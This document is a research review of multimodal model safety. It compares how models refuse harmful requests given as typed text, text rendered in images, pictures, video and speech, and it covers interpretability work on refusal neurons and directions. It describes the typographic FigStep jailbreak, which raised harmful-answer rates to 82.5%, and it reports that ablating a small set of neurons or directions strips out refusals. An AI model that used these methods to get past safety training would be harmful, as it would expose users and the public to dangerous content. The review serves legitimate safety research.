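The best-known evidence that models treat rendered text differently comes from an older paper, *FigStep*, in which Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) tested six open image-and-text models on 500 harmful questions. On average, 44.8% of the typed questions got a harmful answer. When they reworded the requests, rendered them as images and added a neutral typed prompt, the figure rose to 82.5%. They checked the replies by hand and counted a success if any of five attempts produced a harmful answer.

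They then examined activations in three of the models. They paired harmful questions on three topics with benign ones written by GPT-4 and plotted each question's last-layer activation using t-SNE, which maps vectors to two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours close together. In LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, harmful and benign questions formed separate groups when typed, even in the reworded form, but overlapped when written in an image. In CogVLM, the two groups overlapped in every form.

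Groups that overlap on a two-dimensional plot may still be separate in the original space, which has thousands of dimensions. A linear probe would have been a better test. Zou and colleagues later trained one on image requests in a smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, and it was only about 65% accurate, so the overlap Gong and colleagues saw probably reflects a real weakness in that generation of models.

Wang and colleagues found almost the opposite for whole requests. One possible reason is the wording. Gong and colleagues ran their three models on 50 questions in several forms, and the share that drew a harmful answer depended heavily on the combination:

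| Form of the request | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| Plain question, drawn in an image | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| Reworded request, typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Reworded request, drawn in an image | 92% | 90% | 82% |

Rendering the plain question as an image did not make the attack more successful in LLaVA-1.5 or CogVLM, and in MiniGPT-4 it succeeded on four more questions. Harmful answers became common in all three models only when the question was both reworded and rendered. The plain rendered question is the closest match to Wang and colleagues' rendered requests, and it drew few harmful answers in 2023 too. Gong and colleagues' activation maps leave out that form, so they do not show that rendering alone blurs the harm signal.

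The rewording can hide harm even when a model receives the words as text. Gong and colleagues extracted the words from their images with text-recognition software and asked Llama-2-7B-Chat to judge them. It labelled only 40% as harmful.

Reading ability is another possible explanation, but in these older models it made harmful answers more likely. Gong and colleagues tried two other versions of the images and found that harmful answers fell from 72% to between 64% and 68% in LLaVA-1.5, and from 72% to between 22% and 46% in MiniGPT-4. They link the difference to how well each model recognises what is in an image. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of safety if the model reads images poorly. Many of CogVLM's replies, even to typed questions, were meaningless, not refusals.

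Explicit instructions did not fix the problem either. Gong and colleagues added a system prompt telling the models to check any text in the image for harm before answering. Harmful answers fell from 90% to 80% in MiniGPT-4 and from 82% to 64% in CogVLM, but stayed at 92% in LLaVA-1.5.

Newer models do much better on a similar kind of input. Li and colleagues tested ten models on 472 harmful requests, both typed and written in an image beside a neutral typed question. On average, the models refused 92.6% of the typed requests and 87.5% of those in images. For seven of the ten, the two rates were within five percentage points. The refusal rate dropped most for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking (79.2% to 61.7%), Qwen3-VL-2B (85.6% to 72.3%) and Qwen2.5-VL-7B (90.7% to 78.8%).

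This suggests a change between model generations, but the studies also differed in other ways. Li and colleagues chose requests that models consistently refuse as typed text, which favours high refusal rates, and their neutral question differs from Gong and colleagues' prompt. Testing newer models on the 2023 images and older models on the plain rendered questions would separate the effect of wording from that of the model.

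### Does reading the words bring back text safety?

Li and colleagues suggest that newer models refuse rendered requests because they decode the words in the image, and the safety mechanism they learned from text then responds as it would to typed words. They infer this from the finding that models generally refuse rendered harmful text more often than photographs of harm. This would also explain why the directions for typed and rendered requests are nearly the same in Qwen2.5-Omni.

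Some of their results support it more directly. They paired rendered harmful words with an unrelated, harmless typed question, so any rise in refusals had to come from the image. The models refused between 10.6% and 59.9% of these inputs, compared with 0.9% to 6.1% of the same kind of question without an image. Refusal rates for rendered text also track those for typed text across models. The five models that refused typed requests least often also refused rendered ones least often, in the same order.

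A model that can read words in an image may still give them less weight than typed words. *Render Before Reading* (2026) proposes drawing untrusted text as an image so that models are less likely to obey instructions hidden in it. Its tests used harmless instructions, such as replying in French or in German. Six recent models followed a single instruction almost every time, whether it was typed or drawn. When a typed instruction conflicted with a drawn one, all six favoured the typed one, by factors ranging from 2 in Claude Haiku 4.5 to 300 in Kimi-K2.6. It is uncertain whether this makes them safer with harmful requests, because a model that gives drawn words less authority might be less likely to act on them but also less likely to recognise them as a request it should refuse.

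Developers have known about rendered harmful requests since at least 2023, so newer models may instead refuse them because they were trained to. Such training could produce a response to pictures of text that is separate from the response to typed text. Developers who put more work into safety would also tend to have higher refusal rates for both typed and rendered requests, which would explain the matching order.

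Ablation could show whether a model refuses harmful requests written in an image through its text safety mechanism or through a separate learned response to pictures of text. Li and colleagues found the neurons that drive refusal of typed requests, but neither of the two ablation comparisons in their main results isolates words rendered in an image. One covers photographs with a neutral question, and the other covers typed harmful requests averaged over every image condition. When the harmful words appear only in the image, silencing those neurons should remove most refusals if the model relies on its text safety mechanism, but leave most of them if it learned a separate response.

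## Is a harmful picture treated like a sentence describing it?

Models treat a harmful picture only partly like a sentence describing it. When the harm is in a picture and the typed question is neutral, recent models refuse about two-thirds of the time on average. They refuse more often when the image contains the written request instead. Some of the refusals triggered by pictures depend on neurons that researchers found using typed text alone. When researchers ran the same search on pictures, they found very few neurons, and silencing those had no consistent effect on new pictures.

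### Refusal follows the typed question

Li and colleagues built VISAFE-EVAL to separate the effect of the picture from that of the typed question. They started with 1,873 harmful requests and kept 472 that at least eight of their ten models refused as plain text. For each request, they used three kinds of typed question: the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral one asking the model to list the steps of the activity shown. They combined each question with eight image conditions: no image, a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful picture, and the harmful request written as an image in three styles. This gives 24 versions of each request and about 11,300 inputs per model.

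The ten models have between 2 and 32 billion parameters. Six are text models with an image encoder added, and the other four were released as natively multimodal. The table gives the average refusal rate across all ten for the most informative conditions.

| Typed question | No image | Ordinary photograph | Harmful picture | Harmful request written in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the harm | 92.6% | 95.0% | 90.9% | 89.4% |
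| Unrelated and harmless | 2.6% | 13.9% | 18.0% | 29.2% |
| Neutral, about the image | – | not published | 65.3% | 87.5% |

When the typed question states the harm, the image makes little difference on average, but two models are exceptions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of the typed requests when they came alone but 76.9% when a harmful picture came with them. In about half of the cases where it switched from refusing to complying, it referred to the image first. Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often when given any image, even a blank one.

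Li and colleagues report that harmful pictures rarely trigger refusal when sent with an unrelated question, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because there is little to refuse. A model that answers a history question sent with a picture of a weapon has done nothing wrong, and Li and colleagues score refusals in this condition as over-refusal. Most of the increase over the text-only rate also has nothing to do with harm, since the refusal rate is 13.9% with an ordinary photograph and only 18.0% with a harmful picture. InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma-4-31B refused slightly less often with harmful pictures than with ordinary photographs.

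The neutral question is the better test, because the user is asking for help with whatever the picture shows. Refusal rates for harmful pictures ranged from 10.4% in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 93.4% in Qwen3.5-9B. For the written request they ranged from 61.7% to 100%, and all ten models refused the written version more often. The gap was 6 to 10 percentage points in four models and 51 in GLM-4.1V. Li and colleagues suggest, based on this gap, that refusal depends on how much text the model can read out of the image.

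That may be right, but the picture and the sentence don't carry the same information. A request for a phishing email might come with a picture of someone at a laptop, which leaves out nearly everything that makes the request harmful. Some of the gap between pictures and written words must come from this, and even a model that treated both kinds of input identically could show a gap. The scoring is also a problem, because the judge, GPT-4o, saw the typed question and the reply but not the picture. It had to label each reply a refusal or a harmful answer, and a reply that misread the scene fitted neither label. Li and colleagues also don't publish the refusal rate for the neutral question with an ordinary photograph, so it is unclear how much of the 65.3% is a response to harm.

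A comparison of two models suggests that missing information does not fully explain why models refuse harmful pictures less often than text. Qwen3.5-9B and its variant that reasons before replying refused typed requests about equally often (99.6% and 98.5%), and written ones at fairly similar rates (100% and 93.9%). But the standard version refused 93.4% of harmful pictures, while the reasoning version refused 50.8%. Both received the same pictures, so the difference must come from how they handled them. The reasoning version may have settled on an innocent interpretation, or it may only have expressed its caution in ways the judge did not count as refusal.

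### Recognising a concept without judging it unsafe

A model could answer a harmful picture because it cannot tell what the picture shows. In *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts*, Qu, Backes and Zhang (2025) tested separately whether models recognise an unsafe concept and whether they call it unsafe. They collected 1,567 images of 75 concepts, such as swastikas, sexual harassment and assault, and had three experts check that each image showed its concept.

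To test recognition, Qu and colleagues had eight models choose the right concept for an image from four options. Five, including LLaVA-7B and GPT-4V, were right 90% to 97% of the time. The other three scored between 45% and 61%, apparently because the wrong options distracted them. To test judgement, the researchers asked the models general questions, such as whether the image was safe to view on social media. They then replaced the image with a blank one and asked whether an image showing the concept, which they named in the question, would be safe.

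The models called 14% to 70% of the unsafe images unsafe, but called 81% to 95% of the concepts unsafe when they were named in text. The pattern was clearest in LLaVA-7B, which recognised the concept in 93% of images and called it unsafe 95% of the time when it was named in text, but called only 37% of the images unsafe.

The multiple-choice test probably overstates what LLaVA-7B recognises unprompted. It names the right concept among the options, and the wrong options come from different categories, so a rough impression of the image may be enough to choose correctly. The safety question gives no such help. Qu and colleagues found that some errors occurred because models described the ordinary part of an image and left out the offensive part. For an image about cyberbullying, LLaVA-7B described the person and the laptop but not the insult written in the image. The text version also names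 the concept, so the model doesn't have to interpret a scene. The gap between images and text therefore reflects both a difference in judgement and a difference in how much the model has to work out for itself. The recognition scores also exclude the third of replies that gave no usable answer, often because the model refused.

A follow-up experiment separates these somewhat better. Qu and colleagues wrote two more specific questions for each concept, one describing a harmful use of the image and one an acceptable use. For a Confederate flag, the harmful use was a social media post promoting activities, and the acceptable use was a historical documentary about extremist movements. The table shows how often three models judged the same images unsafe under each question. The last column is 100% minus the published accuracy, because the correct answer in that column was "safe".

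| Model | General question | Harmful use described | Acceptable use described |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 52% | 88% | 67% |
| LLaVA-7B | 37% | 95% | 74% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 42% | 91% | 60% |

All three models called more images unsafe when the question described a use, even an acceptable one. The images did not change, so the typed words must have caused the difference. They either pointed the model to what mattered in the image or suggested danger themselves, since a question about extremist movements, for example, already contains much of the harm. Testing harmless images with the same questions would have distinguished these explanations, but no such test was run. Either way, the result fits Li and colleagues' finding in much newer models that the typed question has the greater influence.

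Training on labelled images can make a model better at judging whether an image is harmful. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-7B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correctly classifying images as safe or unsafe. Its accuracy on test images rose from 51% to 88% for unsafe images and fell from 96% to 92% for safe ones. On a separate collection of morally good and bad images, accuracy rose only from 67% to 72%, so most of what the model learned may be specific to the kinds of images in the training set.

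### Few neurons for pictures, many for text

Li and colleagues looked inside their ten models to see why pictures draw fewer refusals. Besides attention, each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, which expands the vector at each position into thousands of numbers, called neurons, and then compresses it again. Li and colleagues also count each number the attention mechanism outputs as a neuron, which gives about a million candidates per model.

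The researchers searched for neurons that drive refusal using 900 harmful typed requests and 900 harmless ones. A linear probe at each layer reduced the million candidates to about 2,000. To test whether the top 500 caused refusals, they silenced each one in turn and measured whether the model became less likely to begin its reply with a refusal. They counted a neuron only if silencing it had a clearly larger effect, averaged over 250 harmful requests, than silencing the control neurons. They ran the three rounds of searching and silencing described earlier, then repeated the procedure with pictures. The picture version used 2,417 harmful and 2,417 safe images, each with the neutral question, and covered one more part of each layer than the text version.

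The text search found 48 to 130 neurons per model, and the picture search found 0 to 9. The next table shows what happened to refusals on VISAFE-EVAL when Li and colleagues silenced each set. "Typed harm" is the average over all eight image conditions with the harmful question, and "picture harm" is a harmful picture with the neutral question.

| Model | Text neurons | Picture neurons | Typed harm, text neurons silenced | Picture harm, text neurons silenced | Picture harm, picture neurons silenced |
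|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 1 | 85% → 13% | 62% → 38% | 62% → 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 4 | 93% → 6% | 56% → 30% | 56% → 80% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 3 | 98% → 87% | 89% → 75% | 89% → 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 | 1 | 97% → 70% | 89% → 63% | 89% → 94% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 9 | 98% → 90% | 93% → 61% | 93% → 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 | 8 | 98% → 58% | 51% → 42% | 51% → 56% |
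| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 | 5 | 88% → 45% | 58% → 44% | 58% → 56% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | 9 | 89% → 40% | 55% → 31% | 55% → 49% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 | 0 | 98% → 72% | 89% → 63% | – |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 | 0 | 73% → 8% | 10% → 11% | – |

Silencing the text neurons cut refusals of typed harm by an average of 43 percentage points and refusals of picture harm by 20. Silencing the picture neurons changed refusals of typed harm by about 1 point on average, and refusals of picture harm rose in six of the eight models that had any picture neurons. The text neurons make up less than 0.01% of each model, and silencing them did little general damage. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models Li and colleagues tested.

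The two models without any picture neurons refused at very different rates. GLM-4.1V refused only 5.7% of the harmful pictures used in the search, so there was hardly any refusal to explain. Gemma-4-31B refused more than 90% of them, but still no single neuron passed the test.

The picture neurons that Li and colleagues did find usually had little effect on images outside the pool used to find them. The contrast was sharpest in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where silencing the one picture neuron cut refusals by 40 points on held-out images from that pool but did not lower them on VISAFE-EVAL.

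The test may also be stricter for pictures. To pass, a picture neuron must have a larger effect than the control neurons, and random changes seem to disturb picture refusals more easily. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing 50 random directions cut refusals by 25 points for pictures but only 3 points for typed requests. If the control neurons for pictures also had larger or more scattered effects, a real picture neuron would have been harder to detect. Comparing the control effects in the two searches would show whether this happened.

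### How pictures come to depend on text neurons

Li and colleagues chose the text neurons without using any images, and the typed question in the picture-harm condition is harmless. Silencing these neurons, which drive refusal of typed requests, still reduced refusals of harmful pictures by 20 points on average. Some of those refusals must therefore depend on neurons that are also used for typed text.

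Silencing the text neurons removed about 47% of refusals of typed harm (43 points out of 92) and about 30% of refusals of picture harm (20 out of 65). Because 49 points of typed refusals also remained, the 45 remaining points of picture refusals can't all be counted as evidence of a separate picture route. Some could run through text neurons that the search missed.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Silencing the text neurons in Qwen3-VL-2B lowered the refusal rate by 87 points for typed harm and 26 for picture harm. In Qwen3.5-9B, the drops were 8 points for typed harm and 33 for picture harm, which seems odd if the neurons mainly serve text. This may be because Qwen3.5-9B refuses typed requests by a wide margin, so losing some neurons rarely changes the outcome, but refuses pictures by a narrower one. The drop in refusal rate depends on that margin as well as on how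 much the model uses the neurons. The average probability of opening with a refusal, which Li and colleagues already used in their search, would be a better measure for this comparison.

These neurons might help the model recognise harm, or they might only help it put a refusal into words. To check, Li and colleagues silenced the neurons and compared the drop in refusals, as judged by GPT-4o, with the drop in stock phrases such as "I cannot". On typed VISAFE-EVAL requests, the first drop was between 0.09 and 1.88 times the size of the second, depending on the model. The lowest ratio was in Qwen3.5-9B, which mostly lost the stock phrases and went on declining in other words. In most of the other models, the decision itself changed. Even in those models, the evidence shows only that pictures and text share a step on the way to refusal. Li and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on the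 first word of the reply and read them at the last input token, where Zhao and colleagues found that text models mostly encode whether they will refuse. A model could recognise harm in pictures and in text separately and then use the same neurons to refuse.

Training experiments provide independent evidence that changes made with text reach pictures. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained older image-and-text models to refuse instead of giving harmful replies, using either only text examples or only picture examples. After training on text, LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to harmful pictures only 0.4% of the time. After training on pictures, harmful typed requests still succeeded 13.9% of the time. This difference would make sense if pictures pass through the machinery used for typed text, but typed text doesn't pass through the machinery specific to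 pictures.

But the training was less thorough than those figures suggest. When Balaji and colleagues put the text of the harmful requests into images, they recovered between 58% and 69% of the behaviour the training had suppressed, in all three model designs they tested. Text training had carried over better to pictures than to words shown in images, whereas Li and colleagues' refusal rates showed the opposite order. This pattern may be specific to these older models, or to training that suppresses particular replies without changing much else.

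### Five directions against fifty

Li and colleagues also claim that text safety occupies about five directions in the activations, while picture safety needs at least 50. To test this, they found the directions along which harmful and safe activations differ most relative to their scatter. They then removed the top 1, 2, 5 and so on up to 100 of these at one layer and counted how many refusals were lost, using stock phrases to identify refusals. Full results with random directions for comparison are available only for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where refusal changed as follows.

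| Directions removed | Typed requests, fitted directions | Typed requests, random directions | Pictures, fitted directions | Pictures, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

The effect on typed requests stops growing at about five directions, while the effect on pictures keeps growing until 50. But the effect of random directions on pictures also grows. Subtracting it leaves 25 points for a single fitted direction, 22 for five, 28 for 50 and 27 for 100, so nearly all of the adjusted effect on pictures comes from the first direction. Li and colleagues correctly note that the adjusted effect grows between five and 50 directions, but the gain is only 6 points, or 3 points when measured from a single direction.

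Removing five text directions lowered refusal by only 5 points, so the directions seem to miss most of what makes this model refuse typed requests. Arditi and colleagues largely switched off refusal in text models by removing one direction at every layer. This test removed the directions at only one layer, so later layers may have restored what was lost.

Three other models show larger increases for pictures. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the loss of refusals grew from 7 to 42 points between 5 and 50 directions, and in Qwen3-VL-8B it grew from 4 to 19. The picture signal in these models could be spread over many directions, but there are no random directions to compare the results with. Pictures may also vary in more ways than sentences do, whether or not they show anything harmful. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this from an effect specific to safety. They also did not examine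 the encoder or the projector, where a model might lose information about harm before it reaches the backbone.

The finding about neurons is therefore better supported than the one about directions. Text neurons had large effects on data not used to find them, in models from several developers. The count of 50 directions depends on a comparison that becomes much weaker when random directions are included.

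### Neurons shared by text, images and audio

Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SafeNexus*, report something that at first sounds like the opposite result, a compact set of safety neurons that text, images and audio all use. They worked with models that accept all three, mainly Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and VITA-1.5, and selected neurons in a different way. Each feed-forward neuron i got the score

s_i = |ā_i| · ‖w_i‖,

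where ā_i is its average activation over a set of inputs and w_i is the vector through which the neuron writes to the rest of the model. A high score means that the neuron is strongly active and has a large influence on the activations that later layers use. In each layer, Yu and colleagues took the top 3% of neurons on harmful inputs and removed any that were also in the top 3% on benign inputs. They did this separately for text, for text with images and for text with audio, and kept the neurons that appeared in all three sets.

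They then masked these shared neurons and measured attack success rates on LinguaSafetyBench, a set of harmful requests made up of text and images.

| Neurons masked | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | VITA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | 33.7% |
| Random neurons, matched to the shared set | 30.7% | 34.5% |
| Shared by text, images and audio | 52.1% | 50.5% |
| All neurons selected with images | 59.1% | 51.4% |

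The shared neurons are a subset of those selected with images. Masking only the shared neurons produced 76% of the effect of masking all the image-selected neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni, and 95% in VITA. It also raised the average attack success rate over combinations of text, images and audio by 16 points in Qwen2.5-Omni and 19 points in VITA, while accuracy on a general multimodal test hardly changed.

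The weak point is the harmful inputs Yu and colleagues used to select the neurons. They added a typed instruction to every harmful request, but not to the benign ones, stating that the request was unsafe and telling the model to refuse. They explain that harmful requests designed to evade refusal may not trigger the model's safety response without it, and that adding it to the benign requests would spoil the comparison. But the same typed instruction appears with text, images and audio. Some of the overlap between the three sets of neurons is therefore probably due to the instruction, since neurons that respond to being told to refuse would show up in all three even if the model recognised nothing harmful in the image or the recording.

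The image tests do not isolate the effect of pictures either. In the Omni-SafetyBench evaluation, the main measure of attack success across input combinations, the images combined a generated picture with written words, so a model could refuse them by reading the words. In half of the LinguaSafetyBench sample, the harm is mostly in the text.

Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, separate harm that is mainly in the text from harm that is mainly in the image. Like Li and colleagues, they test Qwen3-VL-8B, but the teams overlap and the selection methods are nearly the same, so the study isn't an independent check. Masking the selected neurons raised the average attack success rate over ten languages from 20% to 58% when the harm was mainly in the text, and from 31% to 51% when it was mainly in the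 image. Shi and colleagues describe the overlap between types of input as moderate.

In the same model, Li and colleagues found 92 text neurons and three picture neurons, and silencing those three made the model refuse harmful pictures slightly more often. The difference comes largely from how each study selected neurons. Li and colleagues tested neurons one at a time and kept only those that lowered refusal by themselves. Yu and colleagues, like Shi and colleagues, took a fixed percentage of the most active neurons in every layer and tested them as a group. If the response to harmful pictures is spread over a thousand neurons that each contribute a little, testing them one by one might find none, while masking a large group that included many of them would clearly reduce refusals.

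The main findings are compatible. Li and colleagues looked for a small set of individually powerful neurons for pictures and did not find one. Yu and colleagues found a group of neurons that matters when the input includes text, images or audio. Li and colleagues' text neurons affect refusal of both typed requests and pictures, so in that sense they are shared too.

The two studies disagree about how much of picture safety the shared neurons explain. Yu and colleagues conclude that a compact shared set mostly governs safety across types of input, while Li and colleagues found that disabling their text neurons removed less than a third of picture refusals. Li and colleagues' figure is the better guide for pictures, because they used a neutral question, which kept typed harm out of the test, and selected neurons without any instruction to refuse. It probably underestimates the sharing, though,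 since their method would miss weak neurons that serve both text and pictures.

Yu and colleagues have one result that the typed instruction does not easily explain. They tripled the activations of the shared neurons, which they had chosen without using any video, and tested the models on harmful videos with harmless-looking typed questions. Attack success fell from 30.6% to 13.9% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 33.7% to 22.7% in VITA. Making the models refuse more in general could have the same effect. The check for unnecessary refusals covered only typed questions, where refusals rose by less than one point in Qwen2.5-Omni and three in VITA. Repeating the test with harmless videos would show whether the neurons respond to harm in the video or make the models more reluctant to answer questions about any video.

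## Is a spoken harmful request treated like typed text?

Most tested speech models answer a harmful request read aloud about as often as the same request typed. In Qwen2.5-Omni, refusals of both depend largely on the same direction in the activations. But there are large exceptions, such as LLaMA-Omni, a speech model with a safety-trained text backbone, which gives harmful answers to speech about six times as often as to typed text. Researchers know little about harm that lies in the sound itself, because their spoken tests are mostly recordings of written sentences.

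### How often models answer harmful speech

*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu et al., 2025) tested 12 speech models on 246 harmful requests, giving each request both as typed text and as synthetic speech. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 (safest) to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a harmful answer. Human annotators checked 180 scores from across the benchmark and disagreed with three. The table shows the share of requests that drew a harmful answer.

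| Model | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 9.6% | 58.9% |
| VITA-1.0 | 12.6% | 41.5% |
| Freeze-Omni | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| DiVA | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| VITA-1.5 | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.1% | 5.7% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 18.7% | 19.5% |
| SALMONN | 38.2% | 38.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| SpeechGPT | 29.8% | 20.7% |
| Spirit LM | 56.1% | 27.2% |

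On average, the models gave harmful answers to 17.0% of typed requests and 21.5% of spoken ones, but LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 account for the whole difference. Without them, the averages would be 18.2% for typed requests and 15.8% for spoken ones. SpeechGPT and Spirit LM lower the spoken average, probably because they understand speech badly. On spoken multiple-choice questions with four options, they scored 3.3% and 9.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Each of the other eight models gave more harmful answers to speech than to text, but only by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points.

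Peng and colleagues argue that the way a model encodes audio largely determines whether its text safety carries over to speech, but the type of encoding doesn't explain much by itself. Most of the open models, including Qwen2.5-Omni, pass continuous vectors from an audio encoder to the backbone. SpeechGPT, Spirit LM and GLM-4-Voice instead convert speech into tokens from a fixed set, much as a tokenizer does with text. Peng and colleagues favour this second design because GLM-4-Voice behaves almost identically on text and speech, and its typed and spoken requests overlap on a t-SNE plot. But the other two models that use tokens have large gaps between text and speech, while five of the seven open models that use continuous vectors have gaps of 3.2 points or less.

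More recent results on plain speech look similar. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, sent 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to ten open models as speech alone. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 7.1% of the harmful requests and refused 17.1% of the harmless ones. The study did not test typed versions of the requests, so these figures show that the models are fairly cautious with speech but not whether they are as cautious as with text.

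The choice of requests affects the results more than any of these differences. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2-Audio on spoken versions of three sets of harmful requests, each with the same neutral typed instruction to answer the question in the audio. The model gave harmful answers to 2.9% of the requests from AdvBench, 27.5% of those from SORRY-Bench and 51.6% of Gong and colleagues' FigStep questions. Lin and colleagues consider the low AdvBench figure unsurprising because developers often use its questions in safety training. A study that relies on AdvBench therefore tests the requests that models have been trained most to refuse.

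### Why LLaMA-Omni appears both safe and unsafe

Two studies of LLaMA-Omni seem to contradict each other. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) reports that no harmful requests succeeded when given to the model as clean speech. Foo and Lee left the model out of their main experiments because it refused almost nothing.

Djanibekov and colleagues count an attack as successful when the model replies affirmatively, while Foo and Lee looked at whether the model refused. The phrase-matching rules that Djanibekov and colleagues publish for testing defences count a reply as a success only if it contains a phrase such as "Sure" or "Here's the" and no stock refusal. A reply that gives the instructions without such a phrase would count as safe. Djanibekov and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can also classify irrelevant or meaningless replies as safe. A reply that contains neither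 an apology nor a "Sure" would lower both the attack success rate and the refusal rate.

Peng and colleagues' figure of 58.9% fits between the two, because GPT-4o judged the content of the whole reply. Many of the other replies were probably neither refusals nor useful answers. No study has scored the same LLaMA-Omni replies in all three ways, and the requests and voices also differed between studies. The voice is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because LLaMA-Omni gave harmful answers to between 56.5% and 68.0% of requests with every English voice Peng and colleagues tried, including recordings of real people.

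LLaMA-Omni's refusal training evidently still works on text, but speech rarely triggers it. The model gave harmful answers to only 9.6% of typed requests. Its text backbone, Llama 3.1 8B, is not an obvious cause of this difference. Two other speech models with Llama 3.1 backbones, Ultravox and DeSTA2.5, refused 83% and 87% of harmful speech in Foo and Lee's tests.

Peng and colleagues looked for the cause in the last layer of the backbone. On their t-SNE plot, LLaMA-Omni's typed requests separated by intent, but its spoken requests, harmful or not, fell into one cluster. Qwen2-Audio's spoken requests did separate by intent. But the last layer's activation determines the first word of the reply, so the single cluster could mean that LLaMA-Omni was about to answer every spoken request. Activations in its earlier layers may still have differed between harmful and benign speech.

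### Where refusal of speech depends on the harm direction

Foo and Lee tested whether a speech model's refusals come from its audio parts or its text backbone. They had one synthetic voice read aloud 588 harmful requests in 14 categories, 498 of them from AdvBench, and paired each with a harmless spoken request on the same subject. For the main test, they fitted directions on ten categories and measured the effect on 238 pairs from the other four, which covered drugs, hacking, biological and chemical threats, and fraud. A direction that only picked out the subjects used for fitting would do badly here.

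The refusal margin is the natural logarithm of the odds that the model opens with a word such as "Sorry" instead of one such as "Sure", so a margin of 0 means the two are equally likely. Qwen2.5-Omni's average margin of 6.85 on harmful speech corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of refusal. Each drop of 1 in the margin divides those odds by about 2.7.

The first word of this model's reply is a good indicator of whether it has refused. Foo and Lee found that all 300 refusals they checked opened with "I'm", while none of 180 compliant answers began with "I".

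The next table shows what happened when they removed the harmful-minus-benign direction at different points in Qwen2.5-Omni, one at a time.

| Where the direction was removed | Change in margin | Effect on the odds of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Projector output | −0.013 | about 1% lower |
| Projector output, 16 directions together | −0.14 | about 13% lower |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 | about 10% lower |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 | divided by about 12 |
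| Layer 16 | −7.10 | divided by about 1,200 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 | divided by about 9,800 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 | divided by about 230 |

The effect is still about half its maximum at layer 26 of 28. The direction therefore has a large effect in the middle of the backbone but almost no counterpart where audio enters it. Foo and Lee found the same contrast in the four other models they tested. In Ultravox, for example, removing the direction at the projector raised the margin by 0.40, while removing it at layer 20 lowered the margin by 7.69.

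The audio still matters despite the projector result, because the margin fell by 4.7 when Foo and Lee replaced the encoder's output with zeros on 16 clips. Information about harm must therefore reach the backbone in a form that their projector test missed. They averaged the vectors over each clip before fitting a direction. Each vector covers only a fraction of a second, but a request is harmful because of how its words combine, and the backbone can combine them through attention in later layers. Foo and Lee accept that the audio parts could carry information about harm that is spread over many directions or depends on its position in the clip.

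They also added the layer-16 direction to harmless speech, which raised the margin by 7.24. When they ablated the direction and then restored each request's original value along it, they recovered 95% of the lost margin. Restoring a value along a random direction recovered none.

### How much of the effect is about harm

The drop shrinks from 7.10 to 1.79 when the harmless prompts are worded naturally. With the smaller drop, the odds of refusal fall by a factor of about six instead of 1,200. It is also below the threshold of 3.55 that Foo and Lee had set for a large effect.

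Another check suggests that the direction represents refusal as much as harm. Foo and Lee used two other synthetic voices with prompts from XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. Removing the direction lowered the margin by 2.86 and 2.93 on the safe prompts, and by 6.75 and 7.58 in the matching unsafe tests. If the direction represented harm alone, removing it should have made little difference to safe prompts. They therefore call the direction "refusal-linked".

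At layer 8, a probe separates harmful from harmless speech, but ablating the direction barely affects refusal, so auditing a model with probes alone can mislead. The templated wording probably helps the probe, which can do well by recognising the templates. The ablations identify the layers at which the first word depends on the direction, but not where the model computes the decision to refuse.

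### Why a direction fitted on text works on speech

The best evidence that Qwen2.5-Omni treats typed and spoken requests alike is the transfer test described earlier, in which the text-fitted direction reproduced 0.99 of the speech direction's effect on speech. Simple geometry can produce such high transfer even though the two directions have a cosine of only 0.76. Suppose that refusal depends only on the part of an activation that lies along the text direction, and that the speech direction is a mixture of the text direction and something irrelevant to refusal. A harmful spoken request that extends 1 unit along the speech direction then extends 0.76 along the text direction. Ablating either direction removes all of that 0.76, so the transfer is perfect. For a typed request that extends 1 unit along the text direction, ablating the text direction removes the whole unit, but ablating the speech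 direction removes only 0.76 × 0.76, or 0.58. The measured transfer from speech to text was 0.73, so the real model is more complicated, but the calculation explains why transfer from text to speech can work better than the reverse.

Wang and colleagues found a much higher cosine of 0.974 between the speech and text directions in the same model. They used different harmless requests, which can change a fitted direction considerably. Both results indicate a large overlap.

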